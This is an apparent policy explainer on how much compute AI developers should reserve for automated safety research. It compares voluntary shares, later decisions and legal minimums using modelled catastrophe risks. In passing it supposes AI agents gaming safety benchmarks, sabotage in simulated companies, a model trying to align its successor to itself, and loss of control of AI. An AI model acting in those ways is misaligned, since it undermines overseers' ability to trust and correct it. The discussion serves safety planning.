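Compute helps safety most near the start, because the knowledge it produces reduces all later risk. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development proceeds at full speed. If the regulator raises the safety share from 5% to about 15% for the whole period, which reduces service to customers, that chance falls to 58%. If the share instead starts above a third and drops back to 5% by the time AI is halfway to the endpoint, the chance falls to 51%, with the same total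 loss of service. These percentages follow from the risks that Gan assumed and are not forecasts, but they explain why supporters of a reserve want it in place when the crunch period begins.

Gan then made the regulator choose fixed shares before learning which of 13 accounts of safety research was true. In the ten accounts without spillover, choosing early raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with an informed choice under the same limit on customers' losses. Without spillover, the regulator knows how much customers will lose at each share, and the best share within the limit hardly depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

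If safety research also speeds up capability research, this spillover reduces what customers lose when compute moves to safety, and a regulator who knew about it could justify a larger share for safety. In Gan's main case, not knowing about the spillover could raise the risk by as much as 5.9 percentage points. A developer that wanted to choose a share early would therefore learn more from measuring spillover than from waiting to see how productive its safety agents were.

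This answers only part of the objection. Gan compares a fixed share chosen in ignorance with one chosen with full knowledge, which leaves out what a company might gain by adjusting its share as results came in. The developer in the model also always obeys the regulator.

### What a share could buy

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much research a share of its compute would pay for. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's revenue was $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026. According to the research firm Sacra, that was 2.08 times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure, so it spent about $5.56 billion.

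Gan calculates from the company's stock market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of the year. If the other 73% all went to research, research compute cost $4.06 billion in the quarter, and a 6% safety share would be about $244 million. Anthropic's project on weak supervisors used about $22.50 of compute for each hour an agent worked. At that rate, $244 million would pay for 10.8 million hours, or about 21,000 AI researchers working 40 hours a week for the 13-week quarter.

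| | 6% share | 25% share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety research in the quarter | $244 million | $1.01 billion |
| Hours of agent work at $22.50 each | 10.8 million | 45.1 million |
| AI researchers working 40-hour weeks | 21,000 | 87,000 |
| Agents if they run day and night | 5,000 | 20,600 |

A 25% share would be somewhat larger than the 20% OpenAI pledged, but smaller than the share Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024. Gan notes that they wanted companies to spend a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Each figure is a share of a different total, however.

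Both columns are best read as upper bounds. The 73% includes compute for free users and for Anthropic's internal use, so research probably received less, though 73% is not a strict ceiling because paying customers may have used less than 27%. The calculation also gives the entire safety share to AI researchers and leaves nothing for experiments by the human safety staff. The hourly cost comes from a single project, and agents that ran experiments on frontier models would need far more compute. An hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's only if the agent is as good a researcher and does not duplicate what others are doing. If progress grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, moving from 6% to 25% would support more than four times as many researchers but only about double progress.

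The totals are also rising quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. By the same arithmetic, a 6% share would run about 37,000 AI researchers. The amount of compute rose less than the bill because Anthropic bought about half of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more, as Dina (2026) explains in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

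These numbers weaken the case for a large reserve. Even if 21,000 is ten times too high, a 6% share would probably run more AI researchers than any developer has people working on alignment. Supporters of a large reserve can reply that the ratio matters more than the absolute number. At 6%, capability research would have nearly 16 times as much compute as safety research, and at 25% it would have three times as much. If safety has to keep pace with capability, 21,000 AI researchers may be too few when the same arithmetic gives capability research more than 300,000. But if alignment needs a fixed amount of work, however fast capability research moves, 6% might be plenty.

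### Getting ready to use the compute

A developer could keep its promise and still waste the compute because it had not prepared to use it. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research to train AI on and few experts to grade the AI's work. Wehner therefore wants safety researchers to publish their failed experiments and internal notes, and to record their brainstorming sessions. They could also make their software and datasets easier for agents to use. If people wrote detailed research proposals in advance, agents could start on useful experiments before they were able to think of good ones themselves.

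Wehner most wants researchers to build the tools for automated safety research now and fix whatever goes wrong. A developer could then put each new model straight into a working system instead of spending the first weeks of the crunch period on setup. Many of these tools would also help capability researchers. Wehner calls this a significant risk but expects the tools to help safety research much more.

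Benchmarks would address the weak feedback that Wehner sees as the main handicap of safety research. Researchers can train models to have known flaws and score agents on whether they find those flaws, or have some agents attempt sabotage in a simulated company while others try to catch it. A benchmark of safety research as a whole would also show a developer when its AI was ready to use a large reserve, so it might be a better trigger than a coding milestone. It would have to be hard to game, since agents could otherwise raise their scores without making any model safer.

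Wehner also suggests giving safety teams early access to new models. For example, a company could reserve each new model for safety research for a month before giving it to capability researchers. If the company replaced its best model every six months, safety teams would have sole use of the best one for a sixth of the time. Capability researchers could keep using the previous model and their usual compute, so this would slow their work less than handing over all the company's chips for the month. The slowdown would depend on how much better the new model was, and would be greatest for a model that could sharply speed up capability research.

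## The case for deciding the share when the time comes

A developer can build tools, collect data and write benchmarks for automated safety research without promising a percentage of its chips. Some people who want AI companies to be able to move compute to safety would make these preparations and agree on the signs that should trigger the move, but leave the amount open until somebody knows what the compute is for.

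Part of their argument is that extra compute adds little while safety research is limited by labor, as in the example of the 100-person team. A large reserve that starts before AI can do much alignment research would therefore be mostly wasted. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026, raising the safety share from 6% to 25% would have shifted about $770 million worth of compute to safety in three months.

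Nobody knows yet which safety methods will need the reserved compute. Theory and interpretability, for instance, would use very different amounts, so a developer that picks a percentage today has to guess the mix of methods. If the percentage turns out to be too low, its managers may still treat it as the maximum.

The last part of the argument is that a developer who gives up compute and falls behind has less say in how the most capable AI gets built, because customers, researchers and governments pay most attention to whoever leads. Even excellent safety methods may protect few people if most people use a rival's models.

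### Thresholds now, amounts later

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has a fairly detailed version of this position. In August 2026 it proposed that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with advice from AI companies, write guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress. The guidelines would set thresholds of unacceptable risk and a response to each. They would also describe how a company should divide its resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. If a company crossed a threshold, it and the government would consider moving chips and researchers out of the riskiest automated research. The chips could go to safety research, strengthening society's defenses or serving customers.

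IFP does not ask anyone to commit to carrying out the guidelines, and it expects most of the benefit to come from having planned. It also wants any policy adopted now to be worthwhile even if the risks never appear, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. A large standing reserve would probably fail the first test while safety research is limited by labor rather than compute, and it would put cautious companies at a disadvantage if only they adopted it.

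One of IFP's reasons for caution has weakened since August, when it noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup in AI progress. That fall, METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic. The plan also depends on somebody declaring that a company has crossed a threshold, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about one. The AI Futures Project warns that anyone who waits for the Automated Coder milestone may never act, because AI could pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that it has reached that one.

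### One pool of chips

Compute allocation is now almost completely flexible, at least at the one developer that has described its practice to investors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its stock market listing, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. As Gan notes, the company plans and assesses that compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and demand has historically exceeded supply.

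Anthropic's finances give it a reason to keep its chips free to reassign. It buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the scale of those plans, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. But customers can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes. A company with fixed bills and uncertain income will want to use its chips wherever they earn the most.

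Still, a company can promise a fifth of a pool of chips without specifying which chips, just as it can set a budget without setting aside particular dollars. The promise might even be easier to keep when customers leave, since the company would already have paid for the chips they had been using, though capability research would also compete for those chips.

Chips are also not fully interchangeable. Anthropic warns in the same filing that if its needs change, its leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit them poorly. A developer that decided late on a large reserve would have to run its safety research on hardware it had bought for something else.

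Leaving the share open also means that whoever controls the company during the crunch period will set it. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally be able to elect most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over AI research. Leaders who believe that will have a strong reason to favor capability research when they choose the share.

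### Gan's model of the 18 months

Gan's model, in which a regulator divides one developer's compute among three uses, can be used to estimate the downside of committing early. Gan takes two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the 18 months from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts and the 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that at full speed, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. In the model, total compute doubles every six months.

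Three equations describe what the compute does:

pace of capability = φ(F) × √(x × K)

new safety knowledge per month = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)]

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of capability] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at the endpoint. K is total compute, of which a share x goes to capability research and a share s goes to safety. φ(F) is how productive a model of capability F is as a researcher, and it rises tenfold over the period. S is again the stock of safety knowledge.

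A catastrophe here means permanently losing control of AI, and hazard is the chance per month of one happening if none has happened yet. Hazard has two sources. State risk, h(F), builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use, because every month gives it more opportunities to do harm. Step risk, k(F), comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

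Gan had no data for estimating h and k, and instead assumed that half the danger at full speed is state risk and that three quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability range. Since research speeds up as the models improve, the developer covers that second half in about the last three of the 18 months. The figure of 0.086 comes from another judgment, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

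Suppose the regulator raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8% and takes the whole difference from customers, whose share drops to 35.2%. The bracket in the second equation becomes ½ + ½ × √2.95, or 1.36, so the developer learns 36% faster. By month 18, S is 2.11 instead of 1.55. Safety knowledge then cuts the hazard to 12% of its level without that knowledge, compared with 21% at full speed. H falls to 0.86 and the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Gan values customer services by the square root of the compute behind them, so customers lose 11.5% of their services over the period, or about two months' worth.

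Capability research keeps its half throughout, and every new model arrives on the same date as before. This partly answers the fear of falling behind, because a reserve need not come out of capability research. But Gan takes the growth of compute as given, so losing customers never leaves the developer with fewer chips. A real developer that gave its customers 22% less compute for a year and a half would lose income it needs to pay for its chips.

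### What waiting costs

The regulator can also vary the safety share over time. Every schedule in the table after the first reduces services to customers by the same 11.5%, and none takes compute from capability research. Gan reports four of the results. The two in which the developer waits come from applying the same equations to a later start.

| Safety share over the 18 months | Chance of catastrophe |
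|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 5% for 12 months, then 21% | 69% |
| 5% for 6 months, then 16.5% | 63% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 26% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by about month 15 | 51% |

Reserving compute early works better because most of the danger is still to come. With a share of 26% for the first year, the developer enters the final six months with about half the hazard it would have had at full speed. Customers also lose less when they give up compute early, since total compute is smaller then and the models are worse.

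These gains don't depend on the 75% figure. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the best schedule cuts it to 14%. Gan notes that surveys report median estimates of 5% to 10%. The best schedule cuts a 10% risk to 5.3%. In each case, it removes about half of H.

A supporter of waiting can object that, in the model, safety compute is as productive in the first month as in the last. If AI becomes much better at safety research during the 18 months, later compute should be worth more. Gan finds that a steady rise in productivity could overturn the advantage of early compute only if it exceeded about 3.2 times over the period.

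A rise that large is possible, and this possibility is the model's best support for waiting. In the example of the 100-person team, AI researchers made 1,000 units of compute three to five times as productive, depending on how much compute each one needed to run. A developer whose AI learned to do alignment research partway through the crunch period could see a similar jump, and would then do well to save much of its reserve for that moment. Gan defines the start of the 18 months by coding ability, and Wehner expects safety research to be automated later than most capability research.

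The baseline also favors early spending because learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. Five percent of the developer's compute in month 18 is eight times as much as in month 0, yet it produces no more learning. When Gan lets learning grow with the square root of the amount as well, the growth of compute no longer favors early spending. Spending early still has advantages, because early knowledge protects for longer and customers gain more from each chip later, as models improve.

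If AI can do useful alignment research when the crunch period begins, the results suggest a compromise that neither side usually proposes. A developer could promise a high share of compute for the first year and set the later share once it knows more. The commitment would then cover the period when delay does the most damage. The model starts at Automated Coder, so it can't be used to justify a large reserve in the years before that.

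### What ignorance costs

Waiting would still make sense if a developer learned enough in the meantime to choose a much better share. Gan tested this with 13 accounts of safety research that differ in how productive the research is, whether its results still apply to stronger models, whether it causes spillover, and whether danger continues after the 18 months.

In the ten accounts without spillover, choosing constant shares before knowing which account is true raises catastrophe risk by at most 0.28 percentage points, under every limit on customers' losses that Gan tried. When Gan changed other assumptions, such as the length of the period, the increase reached 1.13 points. In the same model, waiting six months adds about 5 points compared with holding a constant share from the start.

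But Gan's measure omits what most worries supporters of flexibility, which is taking compute from customers for safety research that achieves little. The regulator fixes a limit on customers' losses in advance and then reduces risk as far as that limit allows. A regulator who learned that safety research was nearly useless would still impose losses up to the limit, because the model doesn't count the benefit of leaving compute with customers.

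The account where safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline shows the size of this gap. The fixed share lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 97.9% at full speed to 96.8%. Customers give up about as much as they do in the baseline, where the same share lowers the risk by 17 points. Yet the cost of ignorance is zero, because no other constant share within the limit would have done better. A regulator who had known how unproductive the research would be might well have left the chips with customers, or looked for something other than compute to reduce the risk.

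Spillover changes the result much more. Gan assumes that a unit of compute in safety research advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit in capability research. A regulator who doesn't know about this effect overestimates what customers will lose. This mistake raises risk by as much as 5.9 percentage points in Gan's main case, and by as much as 8.4 at the largest customer sacrifice Gan considered.

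In these cases the error is promising too little. If the promise were a minimum, the developer could avoid much of the loss by measuring the spillover and then raising its share. In the main case, knowing in advance whether there was spillover would cut the worst loss from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it at all. Measuring spillover requires some way to tell safety work from capability work. Gan assumes the regulator can see and enforce the shares, but Anthropic's 6% figure relies on best-effort labels.

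### Customers or capability research

In all these schedules the extra compute came from customers. Taking it from capability research instead would slow the developer down. If the capability share fell from 50% to 25%, research would run at 1/√2, or 71%, of its usual pace with the same total compute and models. The developer would finish in month 22 instead of month 18. If compute didn't grow along the way, it would finish seven and a half months late.

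Some delay helps safety because it gives researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability. In Gan's baseline, this benefit outweighs the longer exposure to state risk. Starting from a safety share of 14.8%, moving one more percentage point of compute to safety from capability research lowers the hazard by 25% more than moving it from customers, and delays the finish by about three days.

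That delay also harms customers, who wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes. If all of those chips can serve customers, taking a point of compute from capability research makes customers lose 68% more in services than taking it from them directly. It yields only 25% more safety, so the compute should come from customers. If none of the chips can serve customers, perhaps because the developer built them for training, customers lose 6% less when the point comes from capability research, so capability research should give it up. The two options break even when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after capability research finishes.

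Two other conditions can favor taking compute from capability research. One is that customers have already given up about 30% of their services, which leaves them so little compute that taking more hurts them badly, whatever happens to the released chips. The other is that capability research already gets more than 64% of compute, so losing a percentage point slows it less.

Anthropic may meet the second condition. At least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research, since customers already want more than the company can supply. But not all of that 73% is research, so the research share could be below 64%.

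The choice between the two sources matters little in Gan's baseline. With the best timing and the 11.5% limit, allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one more percentage point. This extra reduction can reach 8.5 points when capability research starts with 65% of compute and the chips freed from it cannot be used to serve customers.

If Mowshowitz is right about the filing, though, capability research is what Anthropic would least want to cut. Gan's model cannot resolve that conflict, because it includes only one developer, which has no aims of its own. Instead of including a rival, the model limits the delay to any capability milestone to 12 months, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the US stopped. Across Gan's best schedules for the two cases, where either all or none of the released chips can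 serve customers, the longest delay is five and a half months. That is well within the limit, but longer than the lead Dickens expects the first company with human-level AI to have, which is a few months at most.

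## The case for a minimum share set by law

A frontier developer that moves compute out of capability research on its own may lose its lead and its customers to rivals that keep going at full speed. The world would then get the same dangerous AI from one of those rivals at nearly the same time. So every company may want all of them to reserve compute for safety and still refuse to go first. A law that binds all of them removes this reason to refuse. It also keeps the leader ahead. If a company is three months ahead and everyone's research drops to half speed, its nearest rival needs six months to reach the leader's current level.

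Some people in and around the companies already see the problem this way. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI development, meaning controlling its speed. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the leading companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China.

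The idea of a fixed fraction is older than the letter. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but there was no penalty for ignoring them. They also set the share in money rather than compute, so a company could have met much of it by paying salaries.

### What the AI Futures Project would require

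In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a tentative plan, worked out in about a week, for the US government to pace AI development. The plan centers on two minimums for every frontier developer. At least 70% of compute would go to running models for outside customers, and at least 25% would go to safety research that the developer publishes or to nonprofits that work on AI safety. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, including all training of new models. The percentages are examples and would apply from the Automated Coder milestone.

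The customer minimum causes most of the slowdown while letting companies keep earning money. An obvious way for a developer to get around it would be to sell model time to a friendly company, have that company generate training data, and buy the data back. The plan would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on what customers do with their models.

The safety minimum would start at around 5%, low enough that companies could spend all of it on capability work without doing much harm. Once the rules seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to 25%. The project's members want a pilot now, with a minimum between 5% and 20%. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but they all favor a moderate trial so that regulators and companies can learn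 how to do it.

The full minimums would be a drastic change. Anthropic spends at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers. At its second-quarter rate of spending, a 25% safety minimum would come to about $1.39 billion a quarter, compared with at most $244 million for a 6% share of research compute. All capability research would be limited to $278 million a quarter. It may have been getting as much as $3.8 billion, minus whatever went to free users and internal use.

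Members of the project have also suggested gentler versions. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize a late July interview in which the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the example of 80% of compute for customers and 20% for all research, with no separate minimum for safety. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed shifting compute away from capability research after companies start publishing audited reports of how they use it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers such reports crucial to nearly every pacing rule.

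| Use of compute | Larsen and Dean's example company today | The same company after the shift | August minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 70% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | 5% |
| Safety and other non-capability research | 4% | 11% | 25% |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% | not listed |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | not listed |

In the November example, most of the compute cut from capability research goes to customers, and safety research ends up with less than half of what the August plan would guarantee it. Restricting capability research allows more time for safety work but doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time that way.

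### How far the minimums would slow AI down

The AI Futures Project ran its August minimums through its forecasting model, using the median assumptions of two of its forecasters. It assumed that the rules would begin at the Automated Coder milestone and that the published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, so capability research effectively gets 10%. The group's later forecast update explains that the model now simulates the leading developer's training run, so it can predict what happens when a policy cuts the compute available for development. In the model, a constant share slows progress, but most of the extra time comes while AI systems are still relatively weak.

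Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

Gan's equations give a delay of similar length for the August minimums. If capability research drops from 50% of compute to the equivalent of 10%, it runs at 45% of its usual pace with the same chips and models. Growth in total compute makes up for some of the loss, and the developer reaches AI that outperforms top experts in month 28 instead of month 18.

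About nine of those ten extra months fall in the first half of the capability range. The second half, where Gan places three quarters of the danger, takes a little under four months instead of about three.

### Why its authors would rather limit risk

The AI Futures Project regards the timing of the delay as a serious flaw in its own proposal. A constant percentage adds most of its delay before the late part of the process, when moving too fast is more dangerous and a month of delay is more useful because much smarter AI can spend it helping with alignment and governance.

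A required percentage is also a crude response when something goes wrong. If a developer catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, working more slowly may help, but the first thing to do is stop using that model. A rule about compute gives the company no particular reason to stop using it. The project would prefer a limit on assessed risk. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate how likely a company's work is to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The company could then stay under the limit in whatever way cost it least, such as by adding monitors or agreeing with rivals to use a safer design that needs ten times the compute.

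Its worked example starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed, a figure that Gan's model borrows. The assessors think that a good regime could lower this to around 40% without letting China overtake the US. With three frontier developers, that means a limit of about 1% a month for each, which gives a total risk of 42% over 18 months (1 − 0.99^54). But pacing is meant to make the period longer, and under a monthly limit the total risk grows with each added month. Over 30 months, three companies at 1% a month would together reach 60%. To end at 40%, each would have to stay below about 0.57% a month.

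Nobody can yet quantify risk with any confidence. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the kind of outside assessment it has in mind, contains no quantitative estimate of risk. Companies would also press the assessors for favorable figures. A share of compute is much easier to define and harder to dispute, so the project would start with shares and move to risk limits as the assessors became more competent.

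A safety minimum might be worth keeping even with a monthly risk limit. The limit rewards a company for staying safe this month but gives it little reason to pay for alignment research that might take years to work. Mowshowitz likes combining the two, though he sees obvious problems in defining what would count toward the minimum.

The project also describes an intermediate option, in which only models at least nine months old may help with AI research. Compared with compute minimums, this would slow progress less at first and more later, which is closer to the project's goal. The nine months would run from the end of a model's training, and one reader objected that this date would be hard to determine.

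The minimums need not stay constant. The project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly. A law could give safety research a large share early, as Gan's results support, and limit capability research most tightly near the end, as the argument above supports.

A trigger set too late would lose most of this benefit. The pseudonymous writer ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would require 25% once a model scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. ptd puts the strongest public model at the time of a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at 169. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI outperforms top experts at about 210. Scores have been rising by about 15 points a year, so the rule would take effect about four months before that point, or less if progress sped up.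 ptd concedes that this is far from enough and defends it as something companies or governments might accept.

### A threshold instead of a percentage

The Institute for Progress would consider moving resources only after a company crosses an agreed threshold of risk. Its examples include a rate of improvement from one model to the next, an AI's discovery of an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and a misalignment incident that does more than a set amount of harm.

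IFP does not specify how much of the freed compute should go to safety and how much to wider use of AI. A company could cross a threshold, give all the freed compute to customers, and add nothing to alignment research. Wider use would still have obvious benefits if the risks turned out to be small. IFP also worries that without a plan, a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers.

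IFP suggests giving companies incentives to move resources, whereas the AI Futures Project would order them to. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could sign contracts that subsidize compute for companies' alignment teams. This would avoid the fight over legal authority, but IFP's recommended budget for the whole center is at least $84 million a year, and a 6% safety share at Anthropic may already cost up to three times that amount in a single quarter. With that budget, the center could pay for a useful pilot but not for anything close to 25% of the industry's compute.

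### What the law says about compute shares

American law barely requires developers to disclose how they divide their compute, let alone dictates how they should divide it. IFP notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only inside the company. Neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. IFP wants companies to publish breakdowns of their compute but recommends against forcing them to.

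The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Under its first deadlines, reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments don't set aside any compute for safety.

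*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but that power would not guarantee safety research a minimum share of compute. The July version of one, the FRONTIER Act, would also have companies report confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to controlling the pace of AI development, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator might enforce such a limit by restricting the compute used to advance capabilities, but that would not guarantee any compute for safety research. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

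In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing soon and complains that nobody has settled what it means. Leicht warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version if no one develops workable rules first.

### Whether the government has the power

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could make companies pace AI development today with little setup, though it acknowledges that some of its proposals may need Congress. A reader who replied to the proposal thinks this skips the hardest step. An agency can use only the powers Congress has given it, and no existing statute mentions the allocation of compute.

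The two most likely substitutes are both weak. One is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court has held that it does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that the judges will resist novel uses of it. The other is the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to make factories produce more of what the country needs. Using it to make data centers do less capability research would reverse that purpose.

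A new statute would take an estimated four to six years to produce a rule in force, allowing time for Congress to pass it, for an agency to hire staff, and for the 12 to 24 months it usually takes to write a rule. Counting from August 2026, the rule would take effect between 2030 and 2032. Members of the AI Futures Project put their median dates for the Automated Coder milestone between 2027 and 2030, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

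Other readers answered that Congress has passed laws within days in an emergency, and that the government already pressures AI companies without clear legal authority. The first reply is better because a law drafted now could pass quickly after a serious incident, and Congress could write the percentages into the statute instead of waiting for an agency to choose them. A minimum enforced through informal pressure would depend on the current president's interest in it.

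Hammond suggests an option between company promises and a legal requirement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust suits. An industry body formed this way could fund outside evaluations and enforce coordinated slowdowns, and it could presumably agree on compute shares as well. No company would then have to commit before the others, but companies could still decline to join.

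### Would China catch up?

American minimums would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead at four to eight months, and IFP puts it at about eight. If Chinese research continued at its present pace, a US delay of ten months or a year would erase the lead.

The project doubts that China would keep advancing at that speed. Chinese companies learn much from American ones by training on the output of American models and adopting algorithms discovered in the US. When American progress slows, they have less to copy. The project therefore thinks China would take about a year to catch up even if the US stopped completely. American companies also cannot protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so by racing ahead they might only build something for China to steal. Kokotajlo would regulate at home first and then invite China to match the rules.

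Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important advantage is in compute, where the US leads by about nine to one. As AI takes over research, more compute means more researchers. Suppose American developers put the equivalent of 10% of their compute into capability research, with half of that coming from safety research spillover, and Chinese developers put in 50% of theirs. If China has one unit of compute in total, the US would be using the equivalent of 0.9 units for capability research and China 0.5. Without the spillover, the US figure would be 0.45, about level with China's.

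That comparison makes the US look stronger than it is, because several competing companies split its compute. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the US can't, and the possibility that export controls on chips fail. The case for minimums therefore relies on those controls. Anthropic wants to tighten them to defend the American compute advantage, and thinks a secure lead would make it easier to engage China on safety. A country that planned to give up some of its lead for safety would have even more reason to protect that lead.

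The AI Futures Project's last reply is that the US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That option makes the policy less risky but also less dependable. Someone would have to judge how close China was from incomplete intelligence, while companies that wanted the limits lifted would have a reason to exaggerate the threat. If the limits were lifted when AI was close to outperforming top experts, development would speed up just when a slower pace was most valuable.

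### Capability work under a safety label

A company that must spend 25% of its compute on safety research has an incentive to choose projects that also improve its models. The AI Futures Project expects most research to contribute to both safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. It proposes requiring companies to publish the research, so that a company using safety compute for capability work would pay for all of that work and share the results with its competitors.

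The projected delay depends heavily on how much safety compute also advances capability. The project's figure of 5% assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute, as Gan also assumes. With no spillover, the endpoint in Gan's equations comes in month 33. If safety compute advanced capability half as much as capability compute, the endpoint would come in month 24, and the minimums would delay it by six months instead of ten. A larger safety minimum could then even speed up AI development, if the extra compute were taken from serving customers.

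Publishing everything would also let Chinese companies read the results. The project would let developers withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, while its auditors made sure that any capability advances were published. This would protect the publication rule but reduce the American lead somewhat. Alternatively, the project suggests keeping the research private and having auditors estimate how much each company's safety work improves its capabilities. The government would then adjust the minimum accordingly, but auditors would have to make the distinction that the publication rule was meant to avoid.

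### Misuse by the government

A government that can tell AI companies how to use their compute could use that power to reward its friends. Some readers of the August plan did not trust the government with so much control over AI. IFP shares some of this concern. One of its five tests for any policy is that it should not create a regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse or that concentrates power in a few companies.

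Fixed shares are fairly hard for officials to abuse. The same percentages apply to every frontier developer, so officials have no easy way to single one out. They could take a bribe to ignore a violation, but the AI Futures Project thinks investigators would catch this more easily than a biased risk assessment, which depends on the assessor's judgment. This resistance to abuse is the best argument for accepting a fixed share despite its poor timing.

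The same percentage can still affect companies very differently. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could meet a 70% customer minimum far more easily than a research laboratory that sells nothing. The laboratory would have to rent out most of its chips, find customers quickly or ask for an exemption. Whoever set the percentage would decide which kinds of company could stay at the frontier, and every exemption would give officials back some of the discretion that a fixed share was supposed to remove.

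## The case that judgment and time are scarcer than compute

Promises, later decisions and legal minimums would all give safety research more compute. Some critics think safety research will run short of human judgment and time instead. With enough chips, automated researchers will produce many findings, but people will still have to tell the sound ones from convincing mistakes. If people can only do that slowly and badly, a large reserve of compute would do little for safety.

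Better judgment can be worth more than additional research. To take an invented example, suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 findings a month, of which 200 are right. Reviewers accept 90% of the right findings and 20% of the wrong ones, or 180 right and 160 wrong, so 47% of the findings the company relies on are wrong. With four times the compute and four times as many equally good reviewers, the company would accept 720 right findings and 640 wrong ones, and the wrong share would still be 47%. If the original reviewers instead learned to accept only 5% of wrong findings, while still accepting 90% of right ones, the wrong share would fall to 18% with no extra compute.

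The number of reviewers is also unlikely to grow as fast as the number of agents. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), AI safety researcher Simon Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents each writing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. A 6% share of Anthropic's compute might keep 5,000 agents running day and night. At the same speed, they would write about 5,000 times as much as those thousand people could read. With a 25% share, the agents would write about 21,000 times as much as those people could read.

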